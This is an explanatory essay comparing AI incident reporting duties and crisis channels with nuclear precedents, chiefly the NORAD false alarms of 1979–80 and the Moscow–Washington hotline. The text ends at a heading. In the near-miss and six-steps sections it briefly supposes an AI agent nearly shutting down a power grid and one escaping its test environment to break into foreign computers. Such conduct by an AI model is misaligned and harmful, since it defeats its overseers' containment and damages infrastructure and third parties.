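# AI incident channels, confidence-building measures and reporting duties compared with nuclear precedents

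## What a near miss is and what learning from one requires

Near-miss learning means studying events that almost ended in disaster in order to prevent actual disasters. Some of the best-known arrangements for it come from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. States adopted a convention on the early notification of nuclear accidents in 1986, months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded. Nuclear plant operators also came to report faults to regulators and to one another. Governments and developers have begun to build counterparts for artificial intelligence. The United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, and the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers of the most capable models to report certain events to the authorities.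 How closely these arrangements resemble the nuclear ones depends on which part of learning each one serves.

### Near misses, false alarms, incidents and accidents

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm, but a safeguard, a person or luck prevented it. In January 1961, an American B-52 bomber carrying two nuclear bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One bomb parachuted into a tree; the other stayed in the aircraft until impact and sank under almost 20 feet of mud. Two years later, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told Pentagon officials in secret that "the failure of two wires to cross" had averted a nuclear explosion, as quoted by Dan Drollette, executive editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

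An accident is an unintended event that causes harm. Goldsboro was a near miss with respect to the bombs, but it was also an accident with respect to the aircraft, since three of the crew died.

Specialists disagree about how large a part luck must play in a near miss. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, count events in which chance played a role in averting failure. The National Academies' *Patient Safety* (2004), a report on American health care, also includes errors that prevention or mitigation kept from harming the patient. Nana, Schleeter and colleagues (2025), who reviewed near-miss reporting for the US Defense Department, also include events that did a little damage. The wider reading, which includes faults caught by safeguards, is more useful here. Even when a safeguard works, the fault still got that far, and an engineer who files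 the event as a success loses the chance to ask how. Until somebody investigates, nobody may know whether a safeguard or luck prevented the harm.

A false alarm is a warning of an attack or failure that is not happening, as when American warning computers displayed Soviet missile attacks in 1979 and 1980. It is a near miss only if somebody might have acted on it with serious results. In its 2022 safety and security glossary, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses "false alarm" more narrowly, for detectors that look for smuggled nuclear material. It uses a separate term, "innocent alarm", when a detector correctly registers material that turns out to be legal. The same distinction would be useful in missile warning, because a radar that picks up a real but peaceful research rocket needs a different remedy from a computer that displays missiles where there are none.

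"Incident" is the broadest of the four words. It covers any event in which a system fails, is misused or behaves unexpectedly, whether or not harm follows. In 2007, for example, the US Air Force mishandled six nuclear warheads. None went off, but the Air Force changed its handling rules afterwards, according to Chatham House, the London policy institute. The IAEA also counts near misses as incidents, along with deliberate unauthorized acts, which by definition are not accidents.

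Even professionals use these words inconsistently. The IAEA warns that the 2008 manual for its public scale of nuclear events used "incident" for what were in effect minor accidents, so the same event could be an accident under the agency's safety standards and an incident on the scale. The Pentagon has its own terms. According to the *Introduction* to a set of articles on near misses in the *Bulletin*, the United States officially recognizes 32 "Broken Arrows", but strictly that label covers only the worst weapons accidents. Counting only Broken Arrows therefore leaves out some similar accidents, which are labelled "Bent Spear" or "Empty Quiver".

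The choice of words matters even more for AI. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) calls an actual harm an "AI incident" and a potential harm an "AI hazard". An incident occurs when the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A $25.6 million fraud that criminals carried out with the help of general-purpose AI, one of the opening cases in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), clearly meets this definition. If an AI agent came within one command of shutting down a power grid, that would not count as an incident, because the grid kept running. A register that uses the OECD's definition of "incident" therefore excludes near misses, while one that uses the IAEA's would include them. The EU and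 California use narrower legal definitions.

### Six steps

Learning from a near miss takes six steps: detect the event, report it, investigate it, share the findings, correct the fault, and tell any rival who might misread the event. Civil nuclear power offers a close model for the first five. In its safety guide on operating experience, the IAEA recommends that every plant run a programme to identify and report its own events, collect those of others, screen them, investigate the important ones, watch for trends, manage corrections, exchange what it has learned, review whether the programme works, and keep records. The six steps treat screening and trend-watching as part of investigation, and the programme review as part of correction.

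Detection means noticing the danger in an event that ended well. It requires instruments and logs, and also a person who is still uneasy despite the good outcome.

Reporting moves that observation to someone with the authority to act. A rule that requires reports only after actual harm does not bring in near misses, however strictly the authorities enforce it. The IAEA addresses this by asking organizations to report deficiencies that could affect safety even where no formal rule covers them. Mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels are separate design choices for AI as well, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* considers both. Armed forces already do a good deal of this kind of reporting for mundane hazards. The systems that Nana and colleagues examined include ones for bird strikes, parachute-drop malfunctions and the Navy's cranes.

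An investigation has to explain both why the event began and why it stopped. The second question is easy to neglect once everyone is safe, but the answer determines how worried people should be. An event that left three independent barriers in place is a maintenance problem, but the design is at fault if the event stopped only because two wires happened not to touch. Investigators cannot examine every small event this thoroughly, so the IAEA asks nuclear plants to screen reports first and then look for patterns across them.

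Sharing lets other people who run similar systems learn from the finding. The IAEA expects a plant's operator to obtain and evaluate experience from other installations, and even from chemical plants, aviation and shipping where it can do so at reasonable cost. Weapons programmes are much worse at sharing. Chatham House argues that secrecy about past incidents inhibits both accountability and learning, and that organizations develop shared biases that also hinder learning. AI has a different difficulty. Shrishak (2023), in *How to deal with an AI near-miss*, points out that efforts to catalogue AI incidents rely on media reports. Journalists will seldom hear of a harm that an engineer prevented, because there is no victim to come forward.

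Correction is the step that changes the hazard, and it can be simple. After the 2007 warhead case, the Air Force began labeling nuclear weapons in storage hangars with placards, among other measures. The IAEA's guide treats a correction as unfinished until somebody has approved it, carried it out, tracked it and evaluated whether it worked.

Telling a rival is unlike the other steps. The IAEA's guide does not cover emergency notification between states, which conventions govern, or security matters, partly because they may be confidential. The need to tell a rival comes from military confrontation, where an event that is harmless on one side can look like the start of an attack to the other. The usual example is NATO's Able Archer exercise of 1983, an uncomfortably realistic rehearsal of nuclear war, although historians still argue over how seriously Soviet leaders took it. If an AI agent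 escaped its test environment in one country and broke into computers in another, it could likewise leave the second country unsure whether the intrusion was deliberate. Although telling a rival is the last step in the list, it often has to happen before anyone has finished an investigation. It also has a drawback that the other steps lack, since a government that explains its mistake reveals a weakness to an adversary.

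### Who speaks to whom

Three kinds of arrangement carry information about such events, and public discussion of AI tends not to distinguish them. A crisis channel, or hotline, is a standing link that lets rival governments reach each other quickly in an emergency. A confidence-building measure is an agreed practice, such as giving notice of tests, that helps rivals avoid misreading each other but doesn't limit their weapons. A reporting duty legally requires a company or operator to tell an authority about a defined class of incident within a set time.

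| Arrangement | Who speaks to whom | When | Under what obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis channel | A government to a rival government | During an emergency, or when one seems close | Usually none to call: the link stands ready and officials decide whether to use it |
| Confidence-building measure | Rival governments to each other | Routinely, often before a test or exercise | A political commitment or a treaty |
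| Reporting duty | A company or operator to a public authority | After an event, within a deadline | Law |

Crisis channels and confidence-building measures help a country inform a rival, but they don't repair the fault that caused the scare, so a country with an excellent hotline could still repeat the same malfunction every year. A reporting duty supports domestic investigation, but a rival government may learn nothing from it and could still be frightened by the next incident, however strict the reporting laws are.

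People use the word "notification" for all of these arrangements. The IAEA alone lists three meanings: a document in which someone tells a regulator that they intend to use a radiation source, a prompt report of an emergency to a national or international authority, and the set of actions taken to alert emergency services. A state's legal duty to notify other states of a nuclear accident combines features from different rows of the table, because it runs between governments, like a hotline, and is binding, like a reporting law. In the IAEA's usage, the notifying state can be the one that first detects a rise in radiation of unknown origin, even if the accident happened elsewhere.

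### What learning does to long-run risk

Suppose that a catastrophe has the same probability *p* every year, independently of what happens in other years. The chance of avoiding one is 1 − *p* for a single year and (1 − *p*)^*n* for *n* years, so the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1% and *n* is 80, roughly the age of nuclear weapons, then 0.99^80 is about 0.45 and the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 55%.

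If the yearly probability instead starts at 1% and falls by 5% of itself each year, it is 0.95% in the second year, about 0.90% in the third and less than 0.02% in the eightieth. Multiplying the eighty yearly chances of escape gives about 0.82, which leaves a total risk of about 18%. However long the period, the total never rises much above 18%, whereas under a constant 1% it climbs towards certainty.

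The figures are illustrative. Nobody has measured the yearly probability of nuclear war or of an AI catastrophe, and the 5% rate of decline is a round number. The second result also depends on how early and how fast the hazard falls. The eighty-year total is about 43% if the hazard declines by 1% a year instead of 5%, or if the 5% decline begins only in the forty-first year. For AI, even assuming a constant hazard may be too optimistic, since developers keep releasing more capable systems and the hazard could rise.

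Survival is poor evidence of which path the world is on. A world with a constant 1% annual hazard gets through eighty years about 45% of the time, and the improving world about 82% of the time, so eighty years without catastrophe favour the improving world by less than two to one. Catastrophes are too rare and too terrible to learn from by counting them. Near misses are more common, and they supply much of the usable evidence if people interpret them correctly.

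### Why people learn the wrong thing

People often do not learn from near misses. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, of Georgetown University, tested this in two sets of studies. In the first, participants rated a project manager whose decisions led to one of three outcomes: the mission succeeded, failed, or was a near miss. They rated the near-miss manager much like the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from those of the manager whose mission failed. Since the participants included NASA employees and contractors as well as students, inexperience alone does not explain the result.

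Dillon and Tinsley next studied people's choices instead of their judgments. Participants ran a simulated rover day by day and could consult estimates of damage to its wheels. Both groups saw failure data, and one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group tended to choose the riskier course.

Dillon and Tinsley's analysis suggests that people felt safer after a near miss without necessarily lowering the probability they assigned to failure. This weakens one possible defense of their reaction, that they were reasoning like a careful Bayesian (someone who revises probabilities as evidence arrives). A Bayesian would lower the estimate a little, because a machine that has come through danger before may be safer than the data suggest. The two researchers speculate that felt risk comes from association and calculated risk from following rules, which would explain how the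 two can differ. If they are right, an organization can feel as though it is on the 18% path while its real hazard stays on the 55% one.

The same pattern appears in hurricane preparation. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found that information about storms that missed by luck can lower people's sense of the risk and their willingness to prepare. The effect depends largely on how the near miss is described. Writing for PreventionWeb, Dillon distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which people take as proof that the system works, from "vulnerable" ones, which they take as proof that it nearly failed. Goldsboro can be described either way. One official could report that the safety devices had worked because the bombs did not explode, while McNamara said that an explosion was averted only because two wires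 failed to cross.

Tinsley has since argued that near misses precede many, if not most, man-made disasters. Because that claim starts from the disasters, it doesn't show how many similar events led to nothing, and an organization that treated every oddity as a warning would soon stop paying attention. But in the case of the space shuttle Columbia, the error was paying too little attention. Foam had struck on at least seven launches before the one in 2003 that ended in the loss of the shuttle and its crew. Peter Madsen, who co-wrote a study of how NASA recognizes near misses, told ScienceBlog, "We tend to over-weigh what happened instead of what could have happened." He and his colleagues found that recognition of near misses rose when the agency stressed a project's importance, and when its leaders emphasized safety relative to goals such as efficiency.

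According to Dillon and Tinsley, managers and their organizations lose a chance to learn when managers are not held accountable for near misses. But the people best placed to report a near miss often caused it, and a manager who expects punishment has a strong incentive to record it as a success.

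## How false alarms changed nuclear warning systems

Between November 1979 and June 1980, American computers repeatedly reported Soviet missile attacks that were not happening. The computers belonged to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US–Canadian headquarters for missile warning. Senators and auditors investigated, and researchers have since obtained many of the secret papers, so these near misses can be traced from the first false display to the repairs.

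NORAD took in data from satellites, which detected the heat of rocket engines, and from radars, which tracked the missiles. It analyzed the data inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado and sent the results to three other command posts: the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, an alternate center in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and some of the radars also sent data directly to these posts, so officers there could compare NORAD's analysis with the sensor readings.

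When a reading looked suspicious, the posts held a telephone conference. A missile display conference involved only duty officers. A threat assessment conference brought in senior commanders, and a missile attack conference would have brought in the President. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) lists 147 missile display conferences about possible threats to North America from the start of 1979 to the end of June 1980. It lists four threat assessment conferences in the same period, and no missile attack conference had ever been held.

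### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD was testing software on the 427M, the computer system that processed its warnings. According to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified papers, a simulated Soviet attack somehow passed from the test into the live display. The Archive reported in a later collection that the screens showed 1,400 approaching missiles. NORAD launched ten fighters. The airborne command post from which the President could direct a nuclear war also took off, but he was not on board.

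NORAD's staff could not tell at first glance that the attack was false, but the sensor data showed that it was. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) relayed Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation within the White House to Zbigniew Brzezinski, the President's national security adviser. Brown wrote that within sixty seconds officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed conditions that could not occur in a real mass attack. The satellites were working normally and had reported no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine-launched missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200. By Brown's account, the officers judged the attack false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD made its formal assessment eight minutes after the data appeared.

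Accounts conflict on whether the nuclear forces raised their alert level. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told President Carter that none had done so. Brown was writing within two weeks of the event, although he was also making a case for the system.

The press reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but the cause was less clear. NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, wrote four months later that he did not know whether a person, a computer or both had failed, and he later acknowledged that NORAD could not replicate the exact failure. Brown nevertheless told Carter that a new rule had "eliminated" the possibility of recurrence. The rule forbade staff to connect the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning.

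That confidence lasted less than four months. On 5 March 1980, during the testing of a new radar site, a computer matched a simulated target to a real one, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). The next day, staff at a satellite ground station in Australia followed a mistaken instruction about a switch, and test data again went out as real. This time NORAD had told all the users 72 hours ahead, switched on warning lights and kept a voice line open. These precautions didn't keep test data out of the live system, but because of them everyone concerned recognized the error at once and no forces reacted.

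Washington handled the Soviet Union less well. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, complained to Carter on 14 November that the earlier alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". According to the Office of the Historian, he was troubled by reports that officers had told neither the President nor the Defense Secretary. In a reply delivered by a mid-level official three weeks later, the United States called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet policy, thought the Soviets had reason to worry and privately criticized American "complacency" about false alerts.

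### June 1980: a chip that wrote the number two

The next fault first appeared on 28 May 1980, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the alternate center's screen showed 9,000 for about as long. Nobody raised an alert, but NORAD began a technical investigation. Six days later the fault returned and lasted much longer. The times below come from a reconstruction by the research site Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), which had to reconcile several conflicting official accounts.

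| 3 June 1980, Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC's screen shows two submarine-launched missiles, then 200 eighteen seconds later |
| 2:27 | SAC sends its alert crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 2:28–2:29 | NORAD reports no detections; SAC's screen clears, and the crews shut down their engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
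| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a missile display conference; soon a screen shows 220 missiles that have supposedly already landed |
| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 2:49 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
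| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no threat |
| 2:57–2:58 | The conference ends, and SAC ends its own alert a minute later |

The national airborne command post taxied into position at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington, but a senior watch officer held it there, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to Brown.

According to Hart and Goldwater, officers disbelieved the screens because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different attacks. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, put the time it took to recognize the false alarm at two or three minutes. Ending the alarm took more than half an hour. The senators said the late threat assessment conference was held to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*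 finds this explanation too generous, since the officers could have ended the alarm much earlier and the higher conference triggered new actions, including the launch in the Pacific.

Robert Gates, a former member of Brzezinski's staff, wrote in his memoir that an aide woke Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report an attack by 250 missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when a third call told him that the alarm was false. The National Security Archive placed this in November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980, which better fits the hour of the calls. If Kimball is right, Brzezinski still believed the attack was real many minutes after the command posts had begun to doubt it.

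On 4 June, NORAD restored its computers to the previous day's configuration to try to reproduce the error and find its source. The error reappeared on the afternoon of 6 June. SAC's screen showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, the Pentagon's showed six and the alternate center's showed 2,020. SAC again sent its crews to start engines. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) confirms that the duty officers needed only a missile display conference this time. They ended it about four minutes after the first false display, but SAC stayed on alert for 17 minutes.

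Investigators blamed a chip costing 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message to check that its lines were open. The message had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip, in the device that prepared these messages, replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route, so the officers there never saw the false warning. The explanation is good but incomplete, because random twos do not produce the counts of six missiles on 6 June or 9,000 on 28 May. Brown also told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected chip fail again.

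### Why the repairs of 1979 did not prevent 1980

After November 1979, NORAD worked on keeping test data out of the live system. The fault of June 1980 was in a part that composed outgoing messages, so rules about testing could not have prevented it. But both events showed that a false message could leave NORAD and set off alerts elsewhere before anyone had compared it with the sensor data. Investigators in 1979 mostly asked how that particular false warning had got into the system. If they had asked how any false warning might get out, they could have found the unchecked outgoing line.

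Brown's memorandum helps to explain why the question was narrow. He admitted errors and promised further work, but concluded that the warning system was "fundamentally sound", and Brzezinski passed this on to Carter as a vindication. Brown and Brzezinski both read the alarm as what Dillon would call a resilient near miss. The evidence partly supported this reading, because the independent sensors had worked.

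Before the November alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors refused for lack of funds. Afterwards the Air Force spent $16 million on a test facility outside the mountain, which did not start operating until 29 September 1980. So on 6 June, NORAD looked for the fault on equipment that could still send bomber crews to their aircraft. A finished facility might have spared the crews this, although engineers would have had to move the suspect hardware there to reproduce the failure of one chip.

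After the false alarm of 3 June, NORAD installed a program to catch the false data, but it did not stop the problem from recurring three days later, as Brown told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). NORAD then switched to a backup computer with entirely different hardware and software.

### The inquiries and the second round of repairs

The repairs that followed were much broader. Hart and Goldwater described programs that traced each message through its preparation to confirm that the output matched the input, and a new display that showed NORAD's officers the messages they were sending. NORAD replaced the imitation attack warnings with plain status messages, so a stray digit could no longer turn a line check into a false warning of attack. Engineers also added a cyclic redundancy check, which attaches to each message a value calculated from its contents.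 If the contents change in transit, the value no longer matches.

Commanders changed the procedures too. SAC's duty officer had been instructed to alert crews at any indication of attack, but under most conditions he now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor readings first. The National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper, notes that the Joint Chiefs redefined the conferences and that SAC would wait for NORAD's confidence or direct sensor data before changing its posture. According to a Pacific Command history published by the National Security Archive, the Joint Chiefs told commanders on 12 and 27 June not to move forces on a computer-generated warning unless sensor data directly confirmed it. The command posts also kept a voice line permanently open. By the mid-1980s, NORAD's director checked with the sensor sites as soon as a launch appeared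 and quickly told everyone on the call whether it was a threat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*.

The Joint Chiefs' order was the most general of these repairs, because it covered false computer messages whatever their cause, but it could not help when a sensor was wrong. In October 1979 a radar on the west coast had mistaken a decaying rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, reported that the radar had indicated "with high confidence" an impact off Oregon. A Soviet satellite system also produced a false alarm in 1983. The main American defense against bad sensors, which predated all these events, was to look for the same attack by two different physical means, infrared and radar.

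Two inquiries disagreed about the underlying cause. Hart and Goldwater worried that the Air Force had divided management among four commands and that purchasing rules made a typical upgrade take five to seven years. They also recommended separating the people who judge whether an attack is under way from those who respond to it. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, agreed in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that management was fragmented but found no evidence that purchasing rules had caused the false alarms. It attributed them to faulty procedures and too few software checks of outgoing warnings. GAO had also criticized the 427M in 1978. It noted that the Air Force did not act effectively on those recommendations and accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the simulated attack reached the screens.

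Some of the corrections lasted. Smith's *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality* describes a later Air Force unit that keeps exercises separate from live warning. But GAO testified in 1985 that false events had not stopped, and it found no evidence of the quarterly progress reports that Congress had recommended. A later GAO report warned that the command posts still processed and displayed data differently, so they could reach different assessments of an attack.

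### Coded locks and the fear of unauthorized use

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the correct code. The United States adopted these locks out of worry about unauthorized use, though no one had fired a weapon without authority. In the late 1950s, Fred Iklé and colleagues at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force, studied how a disturbed or disobedient individual might set off a weapon. Members of Congress who toured NATO bases in 1960 were alarmed to find lone American sentries guarding bombs on allied aircraft, and saw how easily someone might use one without authority. President Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons in NATO in June 1962, four months before the Cuban missile crisis.

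The armed services adopted coded launch controls unevenly. Into the 1990s, American missile submarines could launch without a code from outside the boat. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later wrote that Strategic Air Command had set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until the 1970s. The Air Force denies this. If Blair was right, the locks were in place for years without protecting against unauthorized launch, and counting them would not have revealed the problem.

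A coded lock would have been little help in the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. It stops a person who has no authority to use the weapon, but the danger in a false alarm is that someone with full authority and the right code acts on wrong information. It also does not address accidents like Goldsboro, where the question was whether a crash could complete a bomb's firing circuit.

### Sagan's case and the high-reliability reply

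In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan used the American nuclear record to test two theories of dangerous technology. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are rare but inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, because small faults combine in unforeseen ways and spread before anyone can intervene. The other theory came from Todd La Porte and others at Berkeley, who had studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other hazardous operations that had very few serious failures. They attributed this record to backup systems, constant training, a readiness to learn from error and leaders who put safety first.

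Sagan doubted most that organizations learn from their accidents. The causes of an accident are often ambiguous, so people can choose the explanation that suits them. Investigations take place in a political setting where officials want to avoid blame, and subordinates who fear punishment report selectively. Secrecy also stops units from sharing what they have learned.

The NORAD papers support his account on several points. Officials blamed a wrong tape and a cheap chip, which drew attention away from the organization that had tested on a live system and sent imitation attack messages all day. The State Department told NATO allies that fighters had taken off in November 1979 because of an earlier alert, but Sagan found that there had been none. In June 1980, Brown promised Carter to be "brutally honest internally" while pursuing the repairs "with a minimum of publicity". According to *Meeting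 with Eizenstat on WH Study of Accidental Nuclear War* (Odom, 1980), a White House adviser wanted a study of accidental nuclear war partly because appearing in charge would help politically.

Sagan's most damaging example comes from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile launched from Cuba towards Florida. They had been running a test tape that simulated such a launch when a satellite came over the horizon. In 1979, NORAD's staff again mistook a simulation for an attack.

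La Porte replied that Sagan had turned a description into a prediction. He and his colleagues had reported how certain organizations achieved remarkable safety, and what it required, without promising that any organization could rule out accidents. Their research also fits part of the NORAD record. Independent sensors exposed each false attack within minutes, and trained officers trusted the sensors over the screens. The conference on 6 June ended after about four minutes, while the one on 3 June ended 32 minutes after the first display, although by 6 June everyone knew that NORAD had a faulty computer. NORAD fighters had taken off during the previous November's false alarm, but none did in June 1980.

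Backups can also create hazards. NORAD constantly sent test messages to check its lines, and those messages carried the false warning of an attack. On balance, the high-reliability researchers and Sagan are both right, since NORAD could repair a fault it had found but was slow to look for the next one.

### Luck or reform

The argument that these alarms ended well partly through luck goes further than Sagan's. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* argues that the November alarm would have been much more serious if communications had been down or if radars had picked up an unrelated launch at the same moment. Four Soviet missiles fired in a training exercise on 15 March 1980 did lead to a threat assessment conference, because the possible path of one of them reached Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. If they had flown eleven weeks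 later, during the chip failure, the officers would have lost their best reason to doubt the alarm. Sagan adds that political tension could have made officials quicker to act.

Hart and Goldwater rejected the idea that the country had been close to war in June 1980. They pointed out that starting an aircraft's engines is reversible and that senior civilian and military leaders controlled the many steps after it. This is a strong argument about that morning but a weaker one about the system, because it assumes that the leaders would have received good information in time.

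The number of safe endings is weak evidence about how dangerous the alarms were. If each alarm independently had the same probability *p* of leading to a nuclear launch, the chance that all four threat assessment conferences would end safely would fall to 5% only when *p* reached about 53%. Four safe endings are therefore compatible with very dangerous alarms. For all 147 display conferences about possible threats, the corresponding value of *p* is about 2%, which would still be intolerable for something that happened about a hundred times a year. Even that calculation makes the record look more reassuring than it is, since most of those conferences were probably trivial and none took place during a direct confrontation like the one over Cuba.

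Details of how each false alarm ended would be better evidence of whether reform or luck explains the record. If reform explains it, later false alarms should end earlier, with more safeguards still unused, and the improvement should follow particular repairs. Blair found that warning failures continued after 1980 without triggering alert measures, as one would expect if the new rule about sensor data worked. If luck explains the record, investigators should keep finding alarms that ended only because of the time of day, the political situation or one person's temperament. Exercises could help separate the two explanations by presenting officers with a false attack while a sensor is down or a real test launch is in flight.

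Historians would also need a complete list of the faults, including the routine ones. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no record of the times its computers or communications equipment sent out false information. Its spokesmen told the senators that this happened perhaps two or three times a year.

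## Crisis hotlines from Moscow–Washington to Beijing–Washington

NORAD's repairs made American officers less likely to act on a false warning, but they could not reassure a Soviet officer who saw American bombers starting their engines and had to guess why. Washington and Moscow already had a direct link between their leaders for that purpose. They had agreed to set it up in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis.

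### Slow messages in October 1962

During the crisis, President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had to bargain through ordinary diplomatic channels. According to Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020), some messages took many hours to arrive. The Soviet embassy in Washington sent its telegrams by Western Union, and Anatoly Dobrynin, the ambassador, later recalled that his staff could only pray that the messenger would not stop to chat with a girl. Khrushchev once replied over Radio Moscow because the diplomatic route was too slow. Kennedy also received contradictory letters from Khrushchev, and he and his advisers had to act on guesses about what Moscow intended.

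The idea of a direct link had come up in 1958 without result. On 12 December 1962 the United States proposed one to an eighteen-nation disarmament committee, in a paper on the risk of war through accident, miscalculation or failure of communication. It warned that one side could mistake the other's accident or unauthorized act for a deliberate one, and that in a crisis this might bring a rapid and disproportionate response. The Soviet government accepted the proposal on 5 April 1963, the two sides signed the agreement on 20 June, and the link opened on 30 August. Miller counts this as their first bilateral arms control agreement. Earlier arms talks had failed, and these probably succeeded in part because a telegraph line did not limit either side's weapons.

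Strategists hoped that the link would also help to limit or end a war that had already begun. The American economist and bargaining theorist Thomas Schelling argued that a nuclear war would probably start reluctantly or by accident, and that the two sides would need to communicate to stop it. He pointed out that the facilities for this may not exist unless somebody has thought to provide them in advance.

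### A link for text

The Moscow–Washington link that opened in 1963 carried only text, although films tend to show a red telephone. Officials thought live interpretation would introduce errors and spoken exchanges could become heated, whereas a written message gave its reader time to think. Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian. The telegraph circuit ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, and officials extended the link to the White House in 1967.

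Operators at both ends tested the line every hour, often with passages from literature. Leaders might not need the link for years, so operators needed these tests to know whether it still worked. Literature was also a safer test message than NORAD's imitation attack warnings, since anyone reading a garbled passage was unlikely to mistake it for an ultimatum.

The cable was vulnerable, and in 1965 a farmer in Finland cut it with a plough. A 1971 agreement added satellite channels, which came into service in January 1978. In 1984 the two governments agreed to add fax, which had replaced the teletype machines by 1986. Email followed in January 2008. These upgrades may not be enough for Schelling's purpose. A Harvard group warned in 1983 that the link might not survive anything beyond the most limited nuclear exchange, and the Australian defense scholar Desmond Ball reached a similar conclusion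 in 1991. The details of the link's current protection are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether these warnings still hold.

### The June war of 1967

The best-documented use of the hotline came in June 1967, when Israel fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan. The United States backed Israel and the Soviet Union backed the Arab states, and each feared that the side it backed would draw it into a direct clash with the other. Their leaders had not used the hotline during the preceding weeks of rising tension, but once the war began they exchanged about twenty messages on it while trying to arrange a ceasefire. The American government has since declassified these messages.

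President Johnson used the link largely to persuade Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, that the United States also wanted to restrain Israel and end the fighting. Kosygin complained repeatedly that Israel's conduct did not match Johnson's assurances. On the morning of 10 June, as Israeli troops advanced in Syria, he wrote that Johnson's information about an Israeli halt was wrong. He threatened military action unless the war stopped within hours and warned of a clash that would lead to "a grave catastrophe". Johnson decided he had to look firm and ordered the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

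The crisis eased soon afterwards. Miller says this was at least partly because Israel had finished capturing the Golan Heights that day and was ready to stop. He concludes that the hotline intensified the crisis at one critical moment. Ball read the exchange more favorably and thought its mixture of grave concern and reassurance might have prevented a confrontation. Both readings fit the messages. Kosygin's threat prompted a fleet movement, but without the hotline he might have expressed his anger by moving Soviet forces, and Johnson would have had to guess why.

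About six in seven messages dealt with managing the crisis, and only about one in twenty was a plain threat. These counts do not settle the dispute either, because a single threat may have mattered more than all the routine assurances combined.

Other known uses are similarly mixed. During the India–Pakistan war of 1971, Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, helped draft a hotline message that he later said was meant "to keep up the pressure". President Carter said he sent his toughest message as president over the hotline, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. On 28 December 1984, the Soviet Union reportedly told Washington over the hotline that a missile apparently heading for Hamburg had been launched by mistake. It came down in Finland. This is the use closest to near-miss notification, but it is also the most doubtful, because the story seems to rest largely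 on a report in a British tabloid.

On several occasions when the hotline might have helped, neither side is known to have used it. There is no public record of either side using it to clear up fears about the 1983 Able Archer exercise. Washington answered Brezhnev's complaint about the November 1979 false alarm through a mid-level official, although the hotline was working. Routine arms-control notices have gone through separate offices, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, since the late 1980s.

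### The lines to Beijing

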